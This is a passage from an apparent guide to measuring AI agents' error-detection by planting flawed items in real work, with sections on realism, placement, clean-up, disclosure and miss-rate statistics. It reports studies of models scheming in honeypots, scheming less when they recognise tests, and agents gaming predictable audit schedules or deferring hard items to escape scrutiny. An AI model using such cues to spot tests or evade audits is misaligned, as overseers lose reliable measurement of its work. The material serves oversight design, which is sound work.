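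Comments can also give away a planted flaw. In Wu and colleagues' project, the agent that inserted the bugs also wrote comments justifying them, as an engineer might justify a routine change. A few such comments may add realism, but an agent that sees many could learn to look for them. Mahmud found that comments or specifications in some source material gave away the answer, and excluded those items.

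The company should also plant the unaltered workbook as a correct item, in a different batch from the altered one. Mahmud showed the models both versions of each design separately. Eleven of the twelve models missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, but models rejected anywhere from 2% to 59% of the correct designs. Models that reject many designs sometimes flag a buggy one for the wrong reason. Llama 3.3 70B labelled 74% of the buggy designs as buggy but identified the defect in only 41%. The overseer should therefore give credit only when the agent names the planted flaw.

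### Getting the difficulty right

It is easy to make flaws that every agent finds. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to language models and two commercial reviewing tools. The first set of errors was so basic that the models found nearly all of them. Litvak made the set harder partly by deleting information, such as the sentence in one paper that explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure. The best system then caught 71 of the 100 errors and the worst caught 30.

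Another way to control difficulty is to make several versions of each type of error. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) uses a clean copy of each scientific paper and three altered copies. Each altered copy contains four errors, one of each type, such as mathematics or citations. Each type of error is subtle in one copy, clear in another and blatant in the third. The labels are comparable only within a type, so a subtle citation error may be easier to find than a clear mathematical one. To compare difficulty across types, an overseer should use how often agents find each flaw.

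But choosing flaws by how often agents miss them also creates a bias. Mahmud collected the 22 designs that at least half of the models had got wrong in one version or the other. Average accuracy on these was 67%, compared with 86% on the full set. Mahmud offers them as a challenge for future models, and doesn't treat the 67% as a fair estimate for the models whose errors were used to select them. Similarly, if the delivery company keeps only the flaws that its agent misses, its estimate of the miss rate will be too high. It should discard flaws that are plainly trivial or impossible, using other agents to judge this if it can, and keep a realistic mix of the rest.

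### Do artificial flaws predict performance on real ones?

Software researchers have studied this question for decades because they use mutants to judge sets of tests. Andrews (2005) concluded from programs with known faults that mutants were similar to real faults, while faults seeded by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?* (Just) reports experiments with 357 real faults from five applications. Sets of tests that caught more mutants also tended to catch more of the real faults, and not only because they ran more of the code.

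Mutants are far from a complete match for real faults. Researchers call a mutant *coupled* to a real fault if tests that expose the mutant also expose the fault. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) cites studies in which about 27% of real faults weren't coupled to any commonly generated mutants, and notes that a typical real fault is more complex than a mutant. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?* (2023) compared 32,002 mutants with 144 real faults, using a stricter scale. About 10% of the mutants were strongly coupled to a real fault, and about half of the faults had at least one strongly coupled mutant.

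These studies support using mutants to rank sets of tests. They don't show that a set of tests catches the same share of real faults as of mutants, and an overseer needs the share of real faults caught to estimate how many errors got through. They also concern tests, and an agent, unlike a test, may notice that a planted flaw looks odd. Even for tests, *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) says that nobody had yet systematically compared mutants with real faults in deep-learning systems, where a test may catch a fault in one run and miss it in the next.

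Mahmud made the most direct comparison of mutants and accidental bugs for language models. For each of 42 hardware designs, Mahmud had both a mutant and a bug that a code-writing model had made by accident. The twelve reviewing models missed 28 of 504 accidental bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 mutants (1.8%), so an overseer who had planted only mutants would have underestimated the miss rate by a factor of three. Ten of the twelve models missed more accidental bugs than mutants, but the factor is uncertain because there were so few misses on only 42 designs. Mahmud suggests that accidental bugs are harder to spot because they sit in code that a model wrote to look right, whereas a mutant changes one visible symbol.

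Kumar and colleagues found a much larger gap. They measured five models with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if the model finds most of the bugs and raises few false alarms. The best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 0.847 on the bugs made by rules and 0.066 on 50 real changes from open-source projects.

Much of this drop probably has other causes. The artificial examples had a median length of 5 lines, compared with 117 for the real ones. For the real changes, a program treated the code that programmers had removed or changed as the location of a bug, even though such changes often include reformatting and unrelated tidying. The same model scored 0.364 on a separate benchmark of 50 real changes, for which people had selected the comments a good reviewer should make. This is far below 0.847, but more than five times the score on the paper's own real examples.

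It is worth making test files about as large as the real ones, even though Wu and colleagues found that the extent of the required fix affected difficulty more than the size of the codebase did in eight public coding benchmarks. If the delivery company's real workbooks have forty sheets, it shouldn't plant a flaw in a workbook with two.

Wu and colleagues also had a language model rate their inserted bugs for realism from 1 to 5, and nearly half received a 4 or 5. A human expert judged 27 of 30 randomly chosen bugs plausible in real projects. The models fixed the highest-rated bugs least often. These bugs tended to be choices that an engineer might defend but that lowered the score on the particular data. The human check was small, and a judge may rate a bug as realistic partly because it is subtle.

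Overall, the recent results suggest that simple artificial flaws make AI agents look more careful than they are. Andrews's result on hand-seeded faults points to the opposite bias, so an overseer shouldn't apply a standard correction to the miss rate.

### Generating opportunities in production code

Honeypots have to fit their surroundings too. The easiest way to do this is to put them in real surroundings, as Google DeepMind did in *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*. *AutoHoney*, a 2026 paper, automates this approach with software that generates honeypots inside production codebases, varies their features and evaluates what models do with them. The researchers tested several leading models in four production codebases.

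Some models received a conflicting goal in their instructions as a motive to misbehave, and others found one in planted documentation or in cues within the code. Whether a model had such a goal, how serious the threat to it was, and how broad the task was all strongly predicted how often the model schemed. Urgency had little effect. The content of the goal mattered less than its existence, and even a goal of promoting mechanical pencils led to substantial scheming.

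The researchers supplied the motive, so these rates don't estimate how often an ordinary agent would take such an opportunity. Like DeepMind's prompted runs, they do show that the honeypots can detect scheming. Models that recognised the test usually schemed less, but some still schemed.

An overseer could generate seeded flaws in the same way. The delivery company could put unit errors into copies of its current workbooks and vary one feature at a time, such as the size of the conversion factor or how far the evidence is from the wrong figure. Real material also makes a test harder to recognise. When Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an automated auditor real instructions, tools and code, its test transcripts passed for real use 32.8% of the time, up from 4.6%.

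### Errors that nobody thought of

A method that starts from a list of error types will leave out any type that isn't on the list. Litvak used a list of 62 categories, and together the systems caught 93 of the 100 errors. All seven that they missed were omissions. For example, Litvak deleted a paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged it. He didn't check all 100 errors by hand, so one or two of the seven may be unfair. Still, it is plausible that omissions are harder to catch than wrong numbers, because a reviewer has to know that the missing statement should have been there.

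Litvak says his study's biggest limitation is that nobody knows how the planted errors compare with those in real papers. He chose errors evenly across the categories, but the categories that AI systems handle worst could be the most common or most important in practice.

A record of past errors has a similar gap, because it contains only the errors that someone noticed. Three of the delivery company's 30 recorded errors were missing depots, but there may have been many more. Litvak considers correcting for this by dividing the number of recorded errors of each type by the share that reviewers catch. If they catch only 10% of missing depots, three recorded cases suggest about thirty real ones. But this fails for types of error that reviewers never catch, because those aren't in the record. To find them, the company would have to use the depots' records to rebuild some old reports that nobody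 has complained about.

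## Placing items in the work stream and removing them afterwards

Once the firm in the invoice example has its planted invoices ready, it has to decide how many to put into each month's stack and where. It also has to remove them before someone pays a supplier that doesn't exist.

### How much of the stream to plant

Suppose the firm processes 1,000 real invoices a month and wants results from 100 planted invoices with errors. It can add 20 a month for five months, or all 100 in one month. The second plan is faster but changes the work more. If one real invoice in 1,000 is wrong, adding 20 wrong ones raises the share of wrong invoices from 0.1% to about 2%, and adding 100 raises it to about 9%. An agent that meets an error in about every eleventh invoice may check differently from one that meets an error once a month.

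People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), observers looked for tools among other objects on a noisy background. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In a later version with realistic X-ray images of baggage, observers missed 20% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 46% when only 2% did.

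In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) used planted items to look for the same effect in a working hospital. Over nine months, they added 100 old mammograms to the normal breast-screening work of 14 radiologists. Half showed a cancer, and the other half came from women who had stayed healthy for at least two years. The planted cases raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, which the researchers thought too small a change to affect the radiologists' behaviour. Nine months after the last case, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory session, where the share with cancer was 50%. The radiologists had missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic, compared with 12% in the laboratory. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic.

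The two settings differed in the frequency of cancer, and the radiologists also knew that the laboratory session was a study. Evans and colleagues argue that this knowledge should, if anything, have made the radiologists less careful in the laboratory. The researchers couldn't have raised the frequency in the clinic even to 10%, because the radiologists would have noticed at once.

The miss rate can fall because observers check better, or because they expect more targets and so say "yes" more readily, which also increases false alarms. Researchers separate the two with a measure of sensitivity, *d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate), where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. *d′* was about 1.4 in the clinic, where the false-alarm rate was 20%, and about 1.8 in the laboratory, where it was 27%. This suggests that the radiologists said "yes" more readily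 in the laboratory and also distinguished the cases somewhat better, although the difference in false alarms could be due to chance.

### Planting in order to change the work

Airports plant items partly because of this effect. *Threat image projection* inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of real bags that screeners inspect. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), this practice makes threats less rare, gives screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get, and measures their performance. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports must retrain and pass a test before returning to work if their hit rate falls below a minimum.

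At the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners caught 88% of the projected threats. But 51 screeners who rated 600 of the images judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. If screeners learn to look for these signs, the 88% may be a poor estimate of how often they catch real weapons.

A hit rate measured this way also applies only to screening with projection switched on. The airport leaves it on, so this is the rate it needs. The invoice firm should likewise plant items at a steady rate all year. If it plants them only in March, the March results may understate its miss rate in April, when nothing is planted.

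Planting can also change an agent's work in ways unrelated to attention. After the third wrong amount, an agent may write a short program that compares every amount with its purchase order, which will also catch natural errors. The firm benefits, but it no longer knows how the agent would have worked without the planted invoices.

Increasing the share further can do harm. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) asked students to look for simulated tumours. Under the standard protocol, two people viewed each image, a third settled disagreements, and 4% of images contained a target. Under the alternative, one person made the first pass through each image, and the researchers used the time saved to add fake targets, raising the share to 44%. With the more realistic tumours, students found more targets under the alternative, but false alarms almost tripled to about 20%,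 and *d′* stayed roughly the same. In the invoice job, someone at the firm would have to investigate each false alarm.

Existing programmes plant much less. The Houston Forensic Science Center, a laboratory that mainly serves the city's police, aims for mock cases equal to about 5% of its firearms section's monthly output. Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022) report in *Blind testing in firearms* that this is one mock case a month. The invoice firm could reasonably start at 1% or 2%, provided it can wait for enough results.

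### Whether rarity affects language models

It is much less clear that language models have a low-prevalence effect. A screener's expectations build up slowly through experience, according to CREST, a British centre for research on security threats. An agent in a new session has only its training, its instructions and the items it has processed so far. Any of these could lead it to expect few errors. For example, an agent that has just approved 300 invoices has those approvals in its context when it reads the next one, and may continue the pattern.

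The nearest evidence comes from telling models how many errors to expect. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) describes a passage in which human annotators had marked four language errors. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, reported one error when the prompt gave no number. When the prompt wrongly suggested six, it reported exactly six, but five were trivial or not errors at all. In another passage, a number that was too low led the model to report fewer errors. These are individual cases, and a number in a prompt isn't the same as a run of correct invoices, but they show that a model's expectations can change how many errors it reports.

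A firm could test the effect directly by preparing two stacks of 400 invoices, with the same four wrong invoices in the same positions. In the first stack, the other 396 invoices are correct, so 1% of the stack is wrong. In the second, 196 of those are wrong too, so half of the stack is wrong. The firm would run fresh agents on each stack many times and compare how often they catch the four shared errors and how often they wrongly flag the 200 invoices that are correct in both stacks. Keeping the stacks the same length matters because an agent may get worse on long jobs for other reasons.

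### Random placement and predictable schedules

If the firm puts a planted invoice at every fiftieth position, an agent that notices the pattern can check those invoices and skim the rest. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulated a similar problem, in which a company reports a proportion to a regulator in each of twelve rounds. The regulator audits some of the rounds and flags a report if

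|reported − true| > 1.96 × √(reported × (1 − reported) / *n*),

where *n* is the number of cases that the report covers. For a reported value of 50%, the margin is 3.1 percentage points with 1,000 cases and 9.8 points with 100. A company that covers 1,000 cases and exaggerates by five points will therefore fail any audit.

The benchmark compares several ways of choosing which rounds to audit. The regulator audits one round under the one-shot policy, every third round under the periodic policy, and four randomly chosen rounds under the random policy. Under the suspicion-driven policy, it audits two fixed rounds, but once it sees a gap of more than four points, it audits every round after that. The table shows results for a company that exaggerated in every round, and for one that knew the schedule and was honest only in the rounds it expected the regulator to audit. The report counts are the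 benchmark's exposure totals divided by 50, the amount that each exaggerated report adds.

| Audit policy | Rounds before detection, always exaggerating | Exaggerated reports never audited, always exaggerating | Exaggerated reports never audited, schedule known |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot | 5.0 | 11 | 11 |
| Periodic | 2.0 | 8 | 8 |
| Random | 1.3 | 8 | 8 |
| Suspicion-driven | 4.0 | 4 | 10 |

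No policy ever detected the company that knew the schedule. Drawing the rounds at random didn't help, because the benchmark disclosed the result of the draw. The suspicion-driven policy left the fewest false reports unaudited when the company always exaggerated, but it was nearly the worst against the company that knew the schedule, because that company never did anything to raise suspicion.

Burnat and Davidson then kept the random draw private. A company that always exaggerated was caught after 1.3 rounds on average, and one that guessed which four rounds to report honestly was caught after 2.1. The regulator detected both in all 30 runs. This result follows almost entirely from the design, since the chance of guessing all four rounds correctly is one in 495. The benchmark shows that randomness is useful only if the draw stays secret, but it can't show how a real company or an AI agent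 would adapt, because its companies followed fixed strategies and learned nothing during a run.

The invoice firm should also vary the number of planted items. If every batch contains exactly four, an agent that has found four can check the rest less carefully. The firm can avoid this by giving each position a small, independent chance of receiving a planted invoice.

When an agent misses a planted invoice, the firm can add more to that agent's next batches, in addition to the randomly placed ones, to find out what is wrong. It should leave the results from these extra invoices out of the overall miss rate, because they come disproportionately from periods when the agent was doing badly.

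The simulated companies could also escape detection by reporting fewer cases. If a company cut its report from 1,000 cases to 100, the wider margin hid the same five-point exaggeration from the one-shot, periodic, random and suspicion-driven policies. Requiring a minimum sample size exposed this at the first periodic audit, but would also have flagged a company that really had few cases. An agent can similarly reduce the number of clear results by returning difficult invoices as "needs human review". If it returns eight of twenty planted invoices, the firm has only twelve clear results, probably on the easier ones. The firm should therefore record these returns separately and investigate if they become common.

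### Spreading items over types and over a long run

People miss rare kinds of target even when targets in general are common. In experiments described by CREST, people looking for two targets, one much more common than the other, tend to miss the rarer one. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a baggage-screening game with 78 prohibited items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

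Planting one type of error may therefore do little to help an agent find other types. Chen and Howe recount an earlier experiment in which a frequent decoy helped people find a rare target if both were tools. A water bottle that appeared in 44% of images didn't help them find a gun. If language models behave similarly, an agent that often sees wrong amounts could get better at finding them but still miss duplicate bills. The firm should plant each type of error that matters and calculate a separate miss rate for each.

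Position matters in long jobs because an agent may check the first hundred invoices properly and then start to skim. The firm can divide a stack of 1,000 into five blocks of 200 and place the planted invoices at random within each block. With an average of four planted invoices per block, one run provides almost no information about how the blocks differ. After 25 runs, the firm has about 100 results per block and can compare the first block with the last.

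The agent may not work through the invoices in the order they are stacked. It may sort them by supplier, or divide them among several copies of itself. The firm should check the log to see when the agent opened each planted invoice. It should also avoid planting several errors under one supplier's name, since finding one may lead the agent to the others.

### The register and the clean-up

A register is a record of every planted item, kept where the agent can't read it. At the Houston laboratory, a quality division outside the testing sections prepares the mock cases and keeps the records. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, list what it tracks, including the submission date, the expected and reported results, the analyst and the methods. The invoice firm needs this information too, and it also needs to know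 how to undo each item. An entry might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Item | Invoice 20418, with a digital fingerprint of the file |
| Flaw | €4,310 billed, but the purchase order says €3,410 |
| Expected response | The agent reports the mismatch |
| Location | October stack, position 412 |
| Where it could spread | Payment queue, supplier ledger, emails, the agent's saved notes |
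| Block | The payment system rejects this supplier's account |
| Reversal | Delete the invoice and every record made from it |
| Confirmation | Name of the person who checked, and the time |

The block has to be in place before the agent starts, because the agent may act on the invoice within seconds. An agent that catches the flaw can also cause trouble. It might email the supplier to dispute the bill, and if the firm has altered a real supplier's invoice, a real person will receive the complaint. Using an invented supplier with an email address that the firm controls is safer. An invented invoice is also easier to remove, because the firm can delete it, whereas it must restore an altered one and then have someone process the correct version.

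The Houston laboratory chooses its mock cases partly by which databases their evidence could reach. Its staff provide fingerprints, which it registers under false names in a local police database. The laboratory limits these cases to property and non-violent crimes, because examiners search only the local database for those and so won't send the prints to state or national ones. For DNA, it compares each profile with an internal list of staff and purchased samples before anything enters the national database. This catches the mock profiles, but the programme then can't test the later steps. Similarly, if the invoice firm blocks payment, it can't find out whether the agent would have paid the right account.

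In the mammogram study, the researchers gave the planted cases fictitious names and numbers and blocked them from any official interpretation. Radiologists learned that a case was planted when they tried to enter a final abnormal report on it. An overseer of agents should usually wait until the session ends to reveal planted items, because an agent that learns immediately which invoice was planted could use it to recognise others.

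After the run, a program goes through the register, reverses each entry and searches the listed places for the invoice number and the wrong amount. The firm releases the batch only when every entry has been confirmed. A search for the exact figure won't find everything the agent derived from it. In the delivery company's report, Belfast's missing kilometres also change the total, the fuel figures and perhaps a paragraph recommending new vans. The company should rerun the whole report from the clean workbook instead of correcting one number. It should also delete any notes the agent saved during the test, or a later agent may read that Belfast's vans use too much fuel.

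Some reversals will fail. If 1% do, a firm that plants twenty items a month will release two or three planted flaws each year. When it finds one, it should stop other batches from the same run, trace where the item went, correct the records and tell anyone who received the wrong information. It should also pause planting until it knows why the reversal failed. Rehearsing with a harmless item, such as an invoice for zero euros, would reveal many such problems before they could do damage.

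Poor records can also make test results unusable, even when they harm no one. The Houston laboratory marks some planted bullets with ink that is visible only under ultraviolet light, so that staff can later tell which gun fired each one. In 12 of 570 conclusions, someone had forgotten to add the mark or it had rubbed off during the examination. Neuman and colleagues had to exclude those results because they could not establish the right answer. A firm that identifies planted files only by name would have the same problem if the agent renamed them, so the register includes a digital fingerprint of each file's contents.

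If failing to undo even one planted item would be intolerable, as with drug doses, the overseer can restrict planting to an isolated copy of the work. An agent, unlike a radiologist, can do the same job twice, once on the copy and once on the clean original. This roughly doubles the computing required. The copy also has to be convincing, because an agent whose emails never get a reply may realise that it isn't doing real work.

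### What to tell the agent

The firm can say nothing about planted invoices, or it can include a sentence such as "Some invoices may be planted to check the quality of this work," without saying which ones. Saying nothing gives the agent no new reason to look for them, although a model that knows how companies test agents may still suspect that some are planted.

People can be told that checks exist without being told which items are planted. The radiologists in the mammogram study had agreed in writing to take part, and none reported recognising a planted case. Chen and Howe told their participants about the fake targets and why they were used, because a clinic wouldn't be able to deceive its radiologists.

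Telling the agent that some invoices are planted might make it more careful. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two models reviewed scientific manuscripts containing 145 verified errors. A prompt that emphasised verification raised the share they found from 12.1% to 22.2%, but Kraishan's extra line about checking tool results made no difference. Neither prompt mentioned planted items, so the effect of an announcement could differ from both. If the firm uses one, it should put the same sentence in the instructions for all its invoice work, because a sentence that appears only in test months could make the agent look more careful than it is in other months. The firm also shouldn't say how many invoices it has planted, since the agent may then report about that many errors.

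Honesty is also a concern because developers sometimes need a model to believe something true, such as that a person will read its report of a safety problem or that a command will affect real equipment. If developers and their customers routinely tell models that tests are real work, papers and logs will describe the practice, and later models may learn from them. Those models would have good reason to doubt similar assurances, even true ones. The firm that planted the invoices might never be harmed by this distrust, so it has little incentive to prevent it.

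The reply is that planting an invoice isn't the same as lying about it. Nobody promised the agent that every document in the stack was genuine, and models can already learn from published research that people test them. On this view, the damage to trust comes from false assurances, such as an instruction that says the stack contains no tests.

That distinction seems right, but a planted invoice is still a document forged to mislead the agent. Models already expect tests, which could also mean that some trust has already been lost. How much more could be lost depends on whether learning about forged invoices makes a model less willing to believe its developer, which researchers could test.

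A permanent, truthful announcement avoids most of the problem and has few drawbacks if the planted items are hard to recognise. If the agent asks whether a particular invoice is planted, the firm can decline to answer, as long as it also declines when the invoice is real.

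## Calculating a miss rate from planted items

Over ten months, the invoice firm plants 20 wrong invoices in each monthly stack, and the agent misses 12 of the 200. Its raw miss rate is 12 ÷ 200, or 6%. It might have missed 8 or 17 of another 200 planted invoices of the same kinds, so the firm should report a range of plausible rates as well as the 6%.

### An interval for the rate

A *Wilson interval* works well for low rates and fairly small samples. It includes every true miss rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one. If the results are independent, intervals calculated this way contain the true rate about 95% of the time. The formula is

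(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* is the observed miss rate, *n* is the number of planted flaws and *z* is 1.96. For 12 misses in 200, the interval runs from about 3.5% to 10.2%.

Many people use a simpler formula, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which gives 2.7% to 9.3% here but is unreliable on small samples. If the agent misses one flaw in 20, the simpler interval runs from −4.6% to 14.6%. If it misses none, the interval runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that 20 invoices can prove an agent never makes mistakes. The formula relies on the central limit theorem. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against relying on that theorem with fewer than a few hundred data points, and one of its examples is a benchmark with 20 questions.

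The table shows how the result depends on the number of planted flaws. The last column gives the highest plausible miss rate when the agent catches all of them.

| Planted flaws | 95% interval if the agent misses 10% | Upper limit if the agent misses none |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.8% to 30.1% | 13.9% |
| 50 | 4.3% to 21.4% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 5.5% to 17.4% | 3.0% |
| 200 | 6.6% to 14.9% | 1.5% |
| 500 | 7.7% to 12.9% | 0.6% |

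Halving the width of the interval requires about four times as many flaws. At 20 a month, that can take so long that the firm replaces the model or rewrites the instructions before then. It should then report the results from before and after the change separately, even though each interval will be wider.

### When the agent misses nothing

If an agent's true miss rate is *m*, its chance of catching all *n* planted flaws is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *m* is roughly 3/*n*, a result known as the *rule of three*. An agent that misses none of 60 planted flaws could still have a miss rate of nearly 5%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits the underlying bound to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) and applies it to safety tests of AI models, where ruling out a harm rate of 1% takes 299 trials with no harmful responses.

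A clean result can also help the firm choose between two miss rates. Sixty catches in a row are about 26 times as likely from an agent that misses 5% of flaws as from one that misses 10%, but less than twice as likely from an agent that misses 1% as from one that misses 2%. Kaur gives a formula for the number of clean trials needed to favour the lower rate by a chosen factor. To favour 1% over 2% by a factor of ten, the firm would need the agent to catch 227 planted flaws in a row.

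By the same reasoning, a result that includes a miss can still favor the lower miss rate. If the agent misses exactly one of the 60, the result is still about 12 times as likely at a miss rate of 5% as at 10%, because an agent that misses 10% would usually have missed more. Kaur similarly points out that in benchmarks, observing a single case of harm can be evidence for the lower of two rates when harm is fairly common.

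### How many gold questions are enough?

CrowdFlower's default settings tested workers on four gold questions and required 70% accuracy, so a worker had to get at least three right. A worker who is right half the time gets exactly three right with probability 4/16 and all four with probability 1/16, and so passes with probability 5/16, or about 31%. A worker who is right 90% of the time fails about 5% of the time. With 20 questions and the same threshold, the less accurate worker passes only about 6% of the time, and the more accurate one almost always passes.

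Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, calculated how many control questions (their term for gold questions) a company should use. They considered workers who estimate numbers, such as prices. In their simplest model, each answer is the true value plus the worker's own constant bias plus random noise. The company estimates each worker's bias from the control questions and subtracts it from their other answers. Each control question improves the bias estimate but replaces a question whose answer the company wants.

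If each worker answers *ℓ* questions, *k* of which are control questions, the expected squared error in the final answers is proportional to

(1 + 1/*k*) ÷ (*ℓ* − *k*).

This is smallest when *k* is close to √*ℓ*. For workers who each answer 100 questions, the best *k* is nine, or about 15 if workers also differ in how erratic their answers are.

A second method estimates the workers' biases and the unknown answers together, so it also uses comparisons between workers' answers to the real questions. It needs only about *ℓ*/√*n* control questions per worker, where *ℓ* is the number of questions each worker answers and *n* is the number of real questions. With 100 answers per worker and 400 real questions, that is five. But when Liu and colleagues deliberately used this method with the wrong model of the workers, the best number of control questions rose to almost half of each worker's questions.

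They also tried both methods on 155 students' guesses at the prices of 80 household items, and on 386 people's predictions of the point difference in 245 American football games. The theory predicted the best number of control questions well for football. For prices, the best number was higher than predicted, but using too few did little harm.

*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) repeats the square root as a rule of thumb, but Liu and colleagues wanted the most accurate final answers, while the invoice firm wants to measure a miss rate. Each guess at a price also shows how far off a worker is and in which direction, whereas a planted flaw shows only whether the agent caught it. For 1,000 invoices, the rule gives about 32 planted flaws. If the agent missed three of them, the interval for its miss rate would run from 3% to 24%, too wide for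 most decisions. The firm should instead choose the width it can accept and work out the number of flaws from that.

### When the recorded answer is wrong

Four of the 200 planted invoices may not have been wrong. For example, someone at the firm may have raised a price above the purchase order without knowing that the supplier had agreed to the new price in an email. If the agent read the email and correctly approved all four, the firm was wrong to count them as misses. Removing them gives a corrected rate of 8 ÷ 196, or 4.1%.

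Mistakes in the planted items matter more when the agent's miss rate is low. If an agent misses 1% of real flaws and 1% of the planted items aren't flaws, about half of its recorded misses will come from the firm's errors in planting.

The obvious remedy is to recheck every item the agent missed. *SemStyle* (2018) describes a similar procedure for people rating image captions on CrowdFlower. The researchers revised or removed the few gold questions that workers consistently got wrong.

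Rechecking only the apparent mistakes can make an agent look better than it is, because some of its apparent successes may be wrong too. In the earlier example, a company had a clerk sort 60 emails into categories. If the agent disagrees with the clerk on six of them, its uncorrected error rate is 10%. If a second clerk rechecks those six and finds that the agent was right about two, the estimate falls to four errors, or 7%. But if the second clerk also rechecks a random 18 of the 54 emails on which the agent and the first clerk agreed, and finds one that both put in the wrong category, all 54 probably contain about three such emails. The better estimate is then seven errors in 60, or 12%.

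### Weighting the classes of flaw

The 6% also depends on which flaws the firm planted. Half of the 200 were wrong amounts, and the other half were duplicate bills. The agent missed two of the wrong amounts (2%) and ten of the duplicates (10%). The firm's records suggest that 80% of the real errors in its invoices are duplicates. To estimate the miss rate for real errors, the firm multiplies each class's miss rate by that class's share of the real errors and adds the results:

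(0.2 × 2%) + (0.8 × 10%) = 8.4%.

Weighting usually makes the estimate less precise, because the estimate then relies heavily on some of the results. The standard error is √(Σ*w*²*m*(1 − *m*)/*n*), where *w*, *m* and *n* are each class's weight, miss rate and number of planted flaws. Here it gives a margin of about 4.7 percentage points either way. If the firm had planted 40 wrong amounts and 160 duplicates and found the same two miss rates, the margin would have been 3.8 points. Planting equal numbers is better for measuring each class separately, which the firm may also want to do.

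The weights are estimates too, so the firm should report the weighted rate for several plausible mixes of errors. If duplicates make up 60% of errors, the rate is 6.8%, and if they make up 90%, it is 9.2%. Weighting can't account for a class of error that the firm never planted, because the firm has no miss rate for that class.

### Several flaws in one run

All these intervals assume that each planted flaw is an independent test, but flaws in the same run aren't fully independent, because a decision early in the run can affect many of them. In one month, the agent may write a program that compares every invoice with its purchase order and catch all 20 planted flaws. In another, it may stop after 500 invoices and miss every flaw in the second half of the stack.

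Suppose the firm's 12 misses came from a ten-month period, with eight in one month, three in another, one in a third and none in the other seven. The firm then has good evidence that the agent usually works carefully and occasionally does badly. But it has seen only one very bad month, so it knows much less about how often such months occur than you might expect from the figure of 200.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for benchmarks whose questions come in related groups. When the groups are equal in size, as they are here, the firm can calculate one as follows:

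1. Subtract the average number of misses per month (1.2) from each month's number.
2. Square the ten differences and add them up, which gives 59.6.
3. Take the square root (7.72) and divide by the 200 planted flaws.

The result is a standard error of 3.9 percentage points, compared with 1.7 points if the firm treats all 200 results as independent.

The ratio of the two variances is the *design effect*, here about 5.3. Dividing 200 by 5.3 gives an effective sample size of about 38. Using that sample size in the Wilson formula widens the interval from 3.5%–10.2% to roughly 2%–18%. The wider interval is still approximate, because ten months are too few to measure the variation between months well.

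With equal groups, the design effect is also approximately 1 + *ρ*(*B* − 1), a formula that *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) takes from Kish (1965). *B* is the number of flaws in each run, and *ρ*, the *intraclass correlation*, is the share of total variance that lies between runs. In the firm's results, *ρ* is about 0.23. If the firm spread 200 flaws over 100 runs, two per run, and *ρ* stayed the same, the design effect would be only 1.23, and the interval would be about 11% wider than for independent results. Spreading the same number of flaws over many runs therefore gives a much more precise estimate than putting them in a few.

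The effect varies a lot. Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors on three benchmarks. The clustered error was 10% larger on one reading test but three times as large on another, where each passage came with many questions. An extreme case is *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance with about 45 questions for each underlying rule. Models tended to get nearly all the questions about a rule right or nearly all of them wrong, so the whole benchmark provided only as much information as about 130 independent questions. Accounting for this clustering increased the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

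Running an agent repeatedly on the same planted invoices creates a similar problem. If the same 20 invoices appear in all ten stacks, the firm has 200 results but only 20 different flaws, so it has learned little about how the agent would handle a new one. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models judged each item ten times, and on one benchmark the ten judgements provided as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found that repeated runs could narrow the intervals on a set of programming problems by at most 23%. It recommends calculating intervals by resampling whole problems, keeping all the runs of each problem together.

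Reusing items lets the firm compare two agents item by item. Suppose a second agent processes the same 200 planted invoices and misses 20, so its miss rate is 4 percentage points higher than the first agent's. If the firm compares only the totals, the margin of error on that gap is 5.3 points, so the agents may be equally careful. But suppose both agents missed the same ten invoices, the first missed two more, and the second missed ten more. An item-by-item comparison then has a margin of 3.3 points, and the first agent appears to be better. Miller recommends this paired method whenever two models have answered the same questions. The margin also has to allow for groups of related results, so the firm should add up the differences within each month before squaring them.

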